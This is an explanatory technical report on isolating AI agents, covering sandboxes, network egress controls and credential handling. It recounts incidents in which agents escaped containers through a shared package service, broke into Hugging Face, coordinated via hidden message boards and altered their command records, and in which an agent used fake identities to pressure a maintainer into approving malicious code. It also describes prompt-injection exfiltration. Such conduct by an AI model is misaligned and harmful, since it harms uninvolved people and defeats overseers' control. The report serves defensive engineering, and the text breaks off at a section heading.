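On claude.ai, Anthropic runs the model's code in a gVisor container on its own servers and discards the files after each session. The developer's key is safe because the code doesn't run on the developer's computer. Anthropic mainly has to protect its own systems, and its customers from one another, so a plain container would be a weak choice. The drawback is that Claude has no access to the user's own files and no lasting workspace.

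Unlike claude.ai, Claude Code and Codex work on the developer's actual project, with the tools already installed there, so both isolate code with operating-system rules. They use Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, where Codex also uses seccomp. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* notes that this approach avoids the overhead of starting and managing a container, and reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

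Codex applies its sandbox automatically in its default permissions mode, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, while Claude Code users turn theirs on with a command. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless an administrator has changed that setting.

Claude Code's sandbox restricts shell commands and every program they start, but the built-in file tools and any add-on tool servers run directly on the host, according to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation. Blocking the key only in the sandbox's settings would therefore still let Claude read it with its file-reading tool. A rule in Claude Code's permission settings that denies reading the key applies to both that tool and shell commands, because Claude Code merges those rules into the sandbox's configuration.

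Giving an agent write access to a project creates a separate risk because other software will later run some of the project's files. Git, for example, can run scripts stored in the hidden `.git` folder. Codex keeps that folder and two settings folders read-only. Anthropic offers a separate runtime that puts all of Claude Code under operating-system rules and blocks writes to similar files. On Linux, however, the runtime builds its list of protected files at launch and misses any the agent creates later. Anthropic advises users to review those files after unattended runs.

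Windows had no equivalent of Seatbelt, and Wiesen explains that its existing tools did not suit Codex, so OpenAI built its own sandbox from several parts. AppContainer, Windows' native sandbox, is meant for applications whose needs are known in advance, which rules out a coding agent. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would have cut Codex off from the user's project and tools, and Home editions of Windows lack it. Marking the project as low-trust would have let every low-trust program on the computer write to it.

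OpenAI's Windows sandbox allows a write only if both the ordinary user account and an identity created for the sandbox have permission. The sandbox identity can write only in chosen folders, and changing the permissions to set this up can be slow on a large project. The first version needed no administrator rights, but programs could ignore its network block. The current version runs commands under a separate Windows account that the firewall can block, but an administrator has to set it up. OpenAI keeps the first version as a fallback.

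Anthropic built Cowork for office workers and does not expect them to judge shell commands, so the limits had to hold without the user's help. It chose a virtual machine based on Apple's or Microsoft's own virtualization software. The computer shares only the folder the user selects and a Claude settings folder with the virtual machine. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's own kernel, so they would keep working even if Claude gained full control inside the virtual machine. A link in a shared folder can point to a file outside that folder, so the software that checks paths has to follow the link first and then check where it leads.

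### Moving Cowork's agent loop

Anthropic moved Cowork's agent loop from the virtual machine to the host so that Claude could still respond when the virtual machine failed to start. The move also changed which program could let a command run outside isolation. In Claude Code, a component on the host decides whether each command runs in the sandbox, and Anthropic notes that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get that component to run a command outside it. Cowork had no such component while its loop ran inside the virtual machine.

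The protection now depends on the loop sending all the code Claude runs to the virtual machine. The loop runs outside the virtual machine, so any flaw in it would be on the user's computer. Anthropic's judgment that the loss is small is reasonable, but it rests on an argument about the design, not a published test.

Anthropic also moved Cowork's local tool servers, the add-on programs that give Claude further abilities, onto the host. Inside the virtual machine, they had been hard to audit and tended to break when it changed, and some needed local databases they could not reach from there. This probably matters more to people who install them than moving the loop does, because a virtual machine no longer isolates these programs. Anthropic treats them like any other software a user chooses to install.

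A remaining drawback of the virtual machine is that a company's security software cannot monitor activity inside it. Cowork exports event logs, but administrators receive them only after the events have happened.

### Mature engines and custom parts

Anthropic concludes from these products that mature isolation software held, while the components Anthropic built itself failed. Cowork allowed an upload to an attacker's account, and Claude Code read project settings too early.

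Andronchik and Lokhmakov's results partly agree. Several of the worst weaknesses they found came from product developers' decisions about engines that were themselves sound. For example, Arrakis used a frozen version of its engine, and Daytona used privileged mode. Arrakis's default image also let ordinary programs inside the sandbox access a powerful device.

But the mature engines runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor also had seven flaws between them in 24 months that could let code reach the host. Three of runc's appeared together in November 2025 and repeated a pattern from at least three earlier ones, even though runc had been under public scrutiny for more than ten years. An outside auditor found Cloud Hypervisor's by hand. The project already had a fuzzing test for the affected component, but compiled it and did not run it.

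Anthropic's evidence also covers only one company and a few incidents. The evidence that an engine held is only that nobody reported a break, and Claude's unexplained sandbox escape may have been such a break. A later section covers tests of how often models can break out.

Custom parts may fail more often simply because they implement the policy. No off-the-shelf hypervisor can distinguish a user's Anthropic account from an attacker's, so Anthropic had to write code that could. A developer can't avoid writing such parts, but can keep them small and spend most of the review time on them. The off-the-shelf engine mainly needs to be updated promptly.

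### Matching isolation to the work

The choice depends on who an escape would harm, whether the job needs the user's own tools, and how many small file operations it involves. OpenAI turned to microVMs after its July 2026 incident, which the next section covers. The suggestions below assume the developer has already limited access to files, the network and credentials to what the job needs.

| Work | Isolation | Reason | Check first |
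|---|---|---|---|
| Short calculations on supplied text, without extra packages | WebAssembly runtime, itself under operating-system rules | Nothing to boot and few functions to expose | That the necessary libraries exist in WebAssembly form |
| A coding agent on a trusted project, with the developer watching | Seatbelt, or bubblewrap with seccomp | Works with the tools already installed | That the agent cannot read keys, and that commands stop if the sandbox fails to start |
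| Building and testing Mac applications | Seatbelt | A Linux microVM cannot run them | The same points |
| A coding agent working unattended or on a stranger's code | The whole agent in a microVM, or in a well-configured container if the risk is lower | Covers file tools and add-ons as well as shell commands | What the shared folder contains, and which files the agent changed |
| Office documents, for a user who cannot judge commands | Virtual machine with one chosen folder | The limits hold without the user's approval | Which tool servers run outside it |
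| Code from many customers, mostly calculation | gVisor, with a new sandbox for each session | Keeps most system calls away from the host's kernel, with little slowdown in memory | That the usual libraries work under gVisor |
| Code from many customers, with large builds or many small files | MicroVM, with a new one for each session | The guest kernel handles file calls without interception | Start-up time, and how soon the vendor updates the engine |
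| Testing code that may attack its surroundings | MicroVM on a machine that holds nothing else of value | An escape gains little | Every network route out of that machine |

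## Controlling network access

File limits and network limits each block attacks that the other allows. The script from the previous section needs `note.txt` but not the cloud access key. If the sandbox hides the key but leaves the network open, the script can still read `note.txt` and send it to a stranger. If the sandbox blocks the network but leaves all files open, the script can copy the key into a project file that the developer later publishes. It can also change a program that the developer later runs outside the sandbox, with full network access.

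Either limit alone would have stopped the theft of cloud credentials in Anthropic's internal exercise. Anthropic still recommends both, which makes sense because nobody knows in advance which gap an attack will use.

### A proxy and an allowlist

*Egress* is network traffic that leaves the sandbox. Operators usually control it by giving the sandbox only one route out, through a *proxy*, which is a program that makes network requests for other programs. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, so code inside cannot change its rules. It checks the destination of each request against an allowlist and blocks requests to destinations that aren't on it.

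Blocking direct network connections matters as much as the proxy's list of allowed destinations. A proxy controls only the traffic that passes through it, so a program with another route to the network can bypass it. OpenAI's first Windows sandbox for Codex had this weakness.

Codex has one setting that gives commands network access and another that sends their traffic through a proxy with rules. The proxy is off by default, and OpenAI warns that turning on network access without it gives commands unrestricted access. With both on, commands can't reach any outside destination if the allowlist is empty, and a rule that denies a host overrides any rule that allows it. An entry for `example.com` does not cover its subdomains unless the developer adds a wildcard.

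The proxy also blocks addresses on the user's own machine and on private networks by default, even if a name on the allowlist points to one. Otherwise an agent could use a permitted name to reach an internal service that accepts requests from any machine on its network.

Domain names are a weak point in any such list because computers connect to numerical addresses, and whoever controls a name can change its address between the proxy's check and the connection. According to OpenAI, Codex's check reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. Anyone who expects such attacks should add a lower-level control, such as a firewall.

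An ordinary proxy can check which host an encrypted request is going to, but not the action it would perform there.

### From no network to live access

A sandbox with no network access suits calculations on files the user supplied, but the agent cannot look anything up or install a missing library. Data can still leave through the tool result and the model's answer, so the harness has to control where those go.

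Codex's cloud version has a setup phase in which the environment can use the network to install the software the developer has specified. The agent then works offline unless the developer has enabled internet access. Codex also removes any secrets the developer configured for setup before the agent starts. A malicious package could still run during setup, while both the network and the secrets are available.

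Agents that need to install software while they work can use a *package mirror*, an internal server that supplies packages, instead of contacting public sites directly. The safest kind holds a fixed set of packages loaded beforehand. A more convenient kind fetches packages from public sites on request, but it needs an internet connection and accepts requests from the sandbox.

Cached web pages offer a similar compromise for research. By default, Codex's search tool returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, rather than fetching live pages. This makes it harder for an attacker to plant instructions on a page and have the agent read them minutes later, though OpenAI still tells users not to trust the results.

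A cache limits egress only if it does nothing but return stored pages. OpenAI's research environment had a web cache meant to provide internet content under central controls. In May 2026, agents used the cache to write to Hugging Face and set up a relay there, with access tokens that users had accidentally made public. OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected to the July incident.

Some jobs, such as testing a public website, need live network access. An allowlist can restrict that access to the sites the job needs, but the developer then has to consider everything the agent could do at those sites.

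### How files left Cowork through an approved address

The security company PromptArmor showed why in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork. Its *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the attack described earlier, in which a malicious file led Claude to upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, notes that the default allowlist was meant to help prevent this sort of theft.

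Every component followed its rules, because Anthropic's service was on the allowlist and the attacker's key was valid. The service stored the files in the account linked to the key, and no component checked whether that account belonged to the user.

Anthropic says the sandbox worked perfectly, while PromptArmor blames a known flaw in the isolation of Claude's code execution. Both descriptions fit, since the sandbox enforced its rule correctly but the rule was too broad. Anthropic lists the case among risks it missed, but according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*, people knew of the flaw before Cowork existed. If so, Anthropic could have narrowed the rule before launch.

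Anthropic concluded that each allowlist entry grants every function reachable at that address. A developer reviewing an entry can therefore ask what the agent could send to a stranger with an account there. For example, a code-hosting site usually accepts uploads as well as downloads. An agent that only needs to download from the site should not be able to upload to it, especially with someone else's key.

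Anthropic's fix is a proxy that intercepts traffic to its service, inspects each request, and admits only those with the session's own token. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make the service fetch material from elsewhere.

Unlike the usual design, this proxy runs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program, but a request's origin can be identified inside the virtual machine. However, code with full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the check. Developers can apply the same idea to other companies' services if they know how each service identifies an account.

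### The test behind the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) calls this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish on their own.

The agents were taking the hacking benchmark ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular vulnerability in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first disclosure that it ran the models without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking work because it wanted to measure the most they could do.

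Wijk and colleagues report that the experiments launched tens of thousands of agents across several models. OpenAI traced the intrusion to two of those models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The other was an internal research model of similar size, which was responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI had trained it to persist and to collaborate with other agents, and never meant to release it.

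Each run had its own container with no direct internet access, and the agents were supposed to work separately. They could install software through Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI hosted on its own network. Artifactory needed internet access to fetch packages from public sites when agents requested them. Many sandboxes shared the same copy.

### How a shared service became a way out

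The agents used Artifactory to communicate with one another and to reach the internet. At first, communicating required no hacking. In May, during training, agents began leaving notes for one another in the service, using the shared credentials OpenAI had given them for installing packages. Wijk and colleagues point out that Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate.

To reach the internet, agents had to exploit flaws in Artifactory that let them make it send requests on their behalf. They first succeeded in late May and shared the method through their notes. In late June, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory, and on 4 July their heavy use crashed it.

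OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses it knew about, removed the shared credentials from new runs and restricted what agents could request. It resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, agents were using a different flaw to reach the internet and had set up a new message board. The repair had fixed particular weaknesses but left Artifactory connected to both the sandboxes and the internet.

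On 9 July, an agent escaped its container and gained full control of the virtual machine around it. OpenAI's outbound controls then blocked its attempt to connect to the internet directly, so it went through Artifactory instead. Artifactory did not meet Lampson's 1973 rule that any program a confined program calls must itself be trusted or confined.

Once online, agents looked for material about the benchmark, many because they had been stuck on impossible tasks. OpenAI first said they were looking for test solutions. Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents could already produce the flags and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Some also altered records of their own commands, which a later section covers.

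Agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the public. They also found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed and combined these with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They went from running code on a single Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed. The failures did little to slow the attack because so many agents were sharing what they learned.

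Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. Meanwhile, agents were breaking into OpenAI's research systems, but the Hugging Face attack did not depend on those break-ins.

### What the agents reached

| Organization | What agents reached | What the companies reported as unaffected |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 41 production servers, with full control of at least one; production credentials; four private code repositories; some private data | Public models, datasets and hosted applications; published packages and container images |
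| OpenAI | Administrator access to a research cluster; 956 stored secrets | Customer data; the operation and availability of its products |
| Modal | One customer's exposed application | Modal's own platform and the isolation between its customers |
| JFrog | The copy of Artifactory that OpenAI hosted | JFrog's separate cloud service, which was not involved |

By late July, OpenAI had also found that agents used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on four public services during the incident. They used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read from the other two. Agents also passed data through ordinary public tools, including sites for sharing text and taking screenshots of web pages. OpenAI found no break-in at those sites. The agents used features open to any visitor, so adding such a site to an allowlist also permits this kind of data transfer.

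The statements about what was unaffected are narrower than they may sound. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and said the company had checked its published software. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns that the agents could still have had write access even though no unauthorized package was found among those released, and that some data could still have left even though no bulk copying from databases was found.

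OpenAI's August report supports both warnings. Agents changed a private Hugging Face code repository and proposed merging the change, but the change never reached production. They also took private benchmark files.

Other developers have had similar failures. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

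### OpenAI's network and isolation changes

On 20 July, OpenAI required every workload in the affected research environment to run in a microVM and at first blocked all their outbound network access. It also cut the environment's connection to Artifactory and later removed Artifactory from the environment. These emergency measures closed the known route but also stopped research that needed packages or web pages.

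In its longer-term design, OpenAI is restoring some access but limiting outbound traffic to approved destinations. It is also adding separate controls in case one fails. The table lists the main changes and the failures they address.

| Change | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| MicroVMs for high-risk or untrusted model code | Agents escaped their containers and controlled the virtual machine around them | A service that microVMs can still reach may offer another way out |
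| Isolation for software that handles model output | Agents ran code inside Artifactory and took over the machine beneath it | The isolated software may still have network access |
| One layer of network control at the sandbox and another across the cluster | Flaws in one service were enough to reach the internet | A path that both layers permit |
| Network boundaries that workloads and services cannot change | Agents with administrator access created new public connections to OpenAI's systems | Flaws in the boundary controls themselves |
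| Removal, restriction or replacement of shared services | Artifactory gave agents an indirect way out and a place to communicate | Any shared service that remains |

MicroVMs alone would not have prevented the incident, because the agents got online through the package service. On 1 July, a week before agents regained internet access, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj argued publicly that microVMs were the best choice for agent sandboxes. He had earlier developed Arrakis, one of the five products compared in the previous section. In July, The Stack, a technology news site, concluded from OpenAI's early statements that the problem was the package service, not the design of the sandboxes. The August report partly revises this conclusion, since agents also escaped from containers.

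The second layer of network control is useful only if it also covers traffic from supporting services. OpenAI already had an outbound control that worked when an agent controlled its virtual machine, but Artifactory, a supporting service, had permission to connect. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to prevent the compromise of any single workload or supporting service from opening access to the internet or other internal networks.

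For high-risk work, OpenAI now forbids indirect internet access as well as direct access. Such work may use only a service that supplies cached internet content, and only when a specific workflow needs it. Other research may use that service to fetch live pages after case-by-case approval. The service deserves the same scrutiny as Artifactory because it also sits between sandboxes and the internet, and agents misused the earlier web cache in May. Its safety depends on whether it allows only read requests and whether one agent's use of it leaves traces that another can see.

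### A stricter way to supply packages

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents never needed access to a caching proxy. He proposed that they ask people or other agents outside the sandbox to put packages in a read-only folder. This would have removed the route through Artifactory, and agents could not have left notes in the folder.

For a benchmark with fixed tasks, the developer can load most of the packages in advance. An agent on open-ended coding work may ask for packages that nobody predicted, and having a helper handle each request would slow the work down. If the helper is itself an agent with internet access, its developer has to restrict it to fetching packages, or the sandboxed agent could use it to reach the rest of the internet.

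Keirstead also said that high-security tests normally use a data diode, a hardware device that lets data travel in only one direction. A diode could not separate a sandbox from the model that uses it, because commands have to go in and results have to come back. The model, the harness and the sandbox would all have to be on the same side of the diode. That may be practical for a hacking evaluation at a company that runs its own models, but a developer who calls a model over the internet cannot do it.

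### What critics found missing

Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that a company can change. Without seeing the prompt OpenAI used, outsiders cannot tell what it told the agents about staying within the test environment or how hard it pressed them to finish.

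Forlini also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's, which includes code and evidence from the company's systems. She noted that OpenAI's report left out the example agent messages its staff had shown at a security conference earlier that month, though OpenAI quoted several messages in the summary it published the same day. Leaving out code that others could reuse is reasonable, but it makes OpenAI's account of the route harder to check.

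The evidence for the new network controls comes from OpenAI alone, and its report includes no results from testing them. The independent investigation by Wijk and colleagues examined how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July. Its remit did not include OpenAI's planned fixes or the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note.

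Before that report came out, Covino and colleagues asked what OpenAI had done to secure the sandbox and its other internal systems before testing began. OpenAI has since described the layout and says it had tested and validated the sandbox. It has not explained what those tests covered, so it is unclear whether anyone had tried to escape through Artifactory before the agents did.

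## Handling credentials and tools that act outside the sandbox

Network rules cover only the traffic that leaves the sandbox, and many of an agent's actions happen outside it. To send an email through a connected mailbox, the model produces a tool call, the harness passes it to a mail tool, and that tool contacts the mail service from a machine outside the sandbox. The sandbox's file and network rules therefore don't affect the message. The rights attached to the tool's credential determine what it can read and send.

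Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other programs. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this standard, such as tools for searching a company database or controlling a browser. A browser signed in to the user's accounts gives the agent especially broad access, because the agent can then do nearly everything the user can do on those sites.

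The developer's network rules cover connections to MCP servers that start in the environment where the agent's commands run, but not those that start from OpenAI's own service. Anthropic points out that a user can read a local tool's code and stay on one version of it, while the operator of a remote tool can change its behavior after the user has approved it. Anthropic advises trying unreviewed remote tools on fake data first. However, local tools often run with all of the user's permissions on the computer.

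A trustworthy tool can still return text that shouldn't be trusted. For example, a connector to a code-hosting site may pass every malware check and still deliver a project description that contains a prompt injection. In Claude Code and Cowork, tool calls go through proxies that can inspect the results before the model receives them. Anthropic accepts the added delay because a log is of little help afterward. If an injection leads the agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized request.

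### The confused deputy

This problem is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a system folder, so it had permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. Users could choose a file for debugging output, and one user named the billing file. That user had no permission to change the file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

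A *confused deputy* is a program that holds rights from one party and mistakenly uses them for another who lacks them. Hardy's compiler had rights from both the operators and the user, and no way to specify whose rights it was using for a particular file. The operating system checked only whether the compiler could write to the billing file.

An agent with a connected mailbox can make the same mistake. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the day's mail, and a message from a stranger contains hidden text telling the agent to forward the latest contract. The stranger has no access to the mailbox, but if the agent follows the hidden text, the mail service receives the agent's valid credential and forwards the contract. The compiler received the file name in a separate field, whereas the agent receives the hidden instruction within the text it has to summarize. A harness can label the stranger's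 message as a tool result, but the label does not force the model to treat the text only as data.

A tool server can be a confused deputy too. If a database server logs in as an administrator and answers every agent that calls it, an agent working for a junior employee can retrieve records that the employee has no permission to see. The server should apply the employee's permissions to each request.

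Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and carries the right to use it. With capabilities, the user would have given the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not have supplied one for the billing records. GNU's *confused deputy* says the problem can arise when naming an object is separated from having permission to use it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*.

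Developers can apply the idea to an agent's tools without a new operating system. In the earlier spreadsheet example, the harness, not the model, sets the draft's recipient, so hidden text in a spreadsheet cannot redirect the message. But hidden text can still influence how the agent uses its legitimate access, for example by getting it to put a false figure in the draft.

### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

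Credentials are safest when the agent never receives them. Codex's cloud version, for example, removes secrets used during setup before the agent starts, but the agent then cannot run tests that log in to a live service. A setup script may also have written a secret into a settings file, so developers should search the finished environment for copies.

When an agent needs an outside service, OpenAI recommends a *credential broker*, a program outside the sandbox that adds credentials to approved requests. Code in the sandbox sends a request without a key, and the broker checks the request, attaches the key, forwards the request to the service and returns the response. Loading the key from a secure store into the sandbox doesn't give the same protection, because the agent's code can then read the key.

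A broker prevents code from copying the key but still lets the code use it. During the session, a hijacked agent can send requests through the broker. If the broker checks only where requests go, it becomes a confused deputy itself. It must also restrict actions, for example by allowing the agent to look up one customer's orders and refusing everything else.

The sandbox may still need a credential of its own, if only to connect to the service that runs the agent. That credential should be of little use if stolen. In OpenAI's agent service, the sandbox holds a key that can only connect environments, while the developer's more powerful key stays outside. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain, the operating system's protected password store. Its virtual machine gets a token with reduced rights for that session, which Anthropic says can be revoked without revoking the user's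 own credentials.

| Arrangement | Can code in the sandbox copy the credential? | What a hijacked agent can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary key stored in the sandbox | Yes | Anything the key allows, until someone revokes it |
| Key present only during setup | Only during setup | Nothing, unless setup left a copy |
| Broker outside the sandbox | No | Make any request the broker approves |
| Narrow session token in the sandbox | Yes | The few actions the token covers, until it expires or someone revokes it |

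Narrow credentials also help when someone unrelated to the agent steals them. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that outside attackers stole one of its keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit. The key was for running public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A spending cap or a short lifetime on the key could have reduced the financial loss.

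Developers should test revocation before they need it by revoking a token mid-session and checking that the next request fails.

### Separating reading from acting

Least privilege also applies to tools. Anthropic notes that developers can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that can change live data. The draft-only mail tool in the spreadsheet example follows the same principle.

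Removing a dangerous function from a tool is safer than relying on a label to flag it. OpenAI says Codex always asks for approval before calling a connected tool that is labeled destructive, but it might not ask if the tool's author left out the label.

A system can use one agent to read untrusted text and another to act. Suppose a company wants to prepare payments from suppliers' invoices. One agent, which has no tools, reads each invoice and returns only its number, date and amount. The harness checks that each value is in the right format and passes the values to a second agent, which prepares the payment. The second agent never receives the text of the invoice, so it cannot follow instructions hidden there.

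This arrangement still lets a false amount through, and the second agent won't receive anything the fields leave out, such as a change in payment terms. Adding a free-text notes field would again expose the second agent to hidden instructions. Anthropic also warns against trusting a sub-agent's output more than a raw tool result just because it comes from the developer's own system.

### A theft that the user requested

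Separating untrusted text from the user's request fails when the user supplies the harmful text, as in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, described earlier. A researcher's disguised prompt led Claude Code to send out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 retries.

Anthropic explains that its model-level defenses rely on the user's intent. This helps against instructions hidden in a web page, because following them would depart from what the user asked for. In the exercise, the user's own request included the theft, so the defenses had no departure to detect. The employee had been deceived in an email before the session began. By pasting in the prompt, the employee in effect became a confused deputy, letting the researcher use their rights.

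Anthropic says a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing, but some contractors would surely have asked why a setup task involved sending keys to an outside address. A model could also follow a rule never to send credentials to unknown addresses, whoever asks. But it may not follow the rule every time, so the file and network limits are still needed.

The 24 successes all came from retries of a single prompt, so they don't indicate how often such tricks work in general.

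The prompt was also still a hazard after the exercise. When the team shared it in the company's internal chat, someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read that chat. The team added distinctive text to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### The AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests

An agent with open internet access may not need anyone else's credentials, because it can create its own accounts. Agents created accounts in July 2026 during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models.

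AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, done to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent has to complete a hacking challenge, such as finding protected data. Each agent worked inside a virtual machine that separated it from AISI's other systems. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It also switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking.

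On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. A review then found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Nine of those runs used Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

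| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The number of runs is a better measure than the number of actions, because most of the actions came from one Mythos 5 agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into the open-source project. The agent had apparently mistaken the project for part of the exercise. It created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer into approving the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

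As part of the same effort, it sent malicious material directly to real people. AISI also found attempts to plant hidden instructions for other people's AI systems. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate and left behind accounts that later agents found and used.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment, according to the technical report as reproduced by Willison (2026). AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases people's vigilance only narrowly prevented it.

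No agent escaped or tried to escape the sandbox. The sandbox protected AISI's own systems, but because the network was open, it did not protect anyone else's.

### Why the agents went beyond the task

AISI attributes the behavior to several factors. The agents were persistent, and some of the routes they found to the answer involved deceiving people. The task was hard, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. OpenAI's agents had also looked for a way out when their tasks were impossible. But impossible tasks cannot fully explain the behavior, because some of AISI's agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed.

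AISI also blames its own choices. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. It had general security monitoring, but nothing designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It had not told the agents to avoid social engineering or to limit their use of the internet, because this had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

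A follow-up experiment suggests that such an instruction would have helped, but not reliably. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took a summary of the agent's progress from just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They added information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let Mythos 5 continue with simulated tools. With 16 such additions, it continued the attack in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An instruction in the original prompt might work better than one in a summary, but a 12% failure rate is far too high when the instruction is the only safeguard.

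Once the summary had about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still attacked when it resumed the task. Asking an agent whether an action is acceptable is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will take that action.

### How far the test conditions limit the conclusion

AISI cautions that it observed a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot say how likely they are elsewhere. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that the network was open and the filters were off. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute made a similar point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks."

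The setup matters, so the rate of 9 runs in 43 is weak evidence of how an office assistant would behave with its filters on and a harmless task. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on its publicly available Fable 5 would have blocked three similar incidents from its own evaluations.

AISI says the configurations it tested are not commercially available. But Anthropic offers Mythos 5 without Fable 5's safety filters to invited organizations for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. An organization in that program that also gave the model open internet access would recreate much of AISI's setup.

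Permissive conditions also don't explain why some models behaved so much worse than others. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models, all with their filters off, through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge specified a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
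|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The differences are large, but the low scores don't prove that the newer Anthropic models are safer. Those models often raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test, which may have made them behave better. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret. In 89% of runs, it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet.

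GPT-5.5's zero is not very reassuring either. When it did not complete an attack, its main stated reasons were practical obstacles, as were those of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up on a route because it could not get an email address or create an account. Such obstacles help, but a developer cannot rely on other companies' sign-up checks to contain an agent. Unless a task needs new accounts, the agent's network rules should prevent it from creating them.

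AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations after the incident and resumed most of its work around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI now requires a justification for giving an agent internet access, and it is adding checks that each task can be solved within the rules.

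## Approving exceptions to the limits

Even well-chosen limits sometimes block a step that the task needs. Suppose a coding agent in a sandbox without network access needs to install a missing library. In Codex, the agent can ask to run the installation command outside the sandbox, and the harness holds the command until it gets an answer. Approval applies only to that request and doesn't change the sandbox's limits. If the request is denied, the agent has to find a safer way or stop.

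A user, an administrator or a second model can decide whether to allow an exception. The user responds to a prompt on the screen, and the second model judges each request as it arrives. The administrator decides in advance by setting fixed rules. OpenAI, for example, supports rules that allow, forbid or require a prompt for commands beginning with particular words. Administrators can also restrict who reviews requests in Codex, and can set Claude Code's starting mode or turn off its automated reviewer.

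### The settings in Codex and Claude Code

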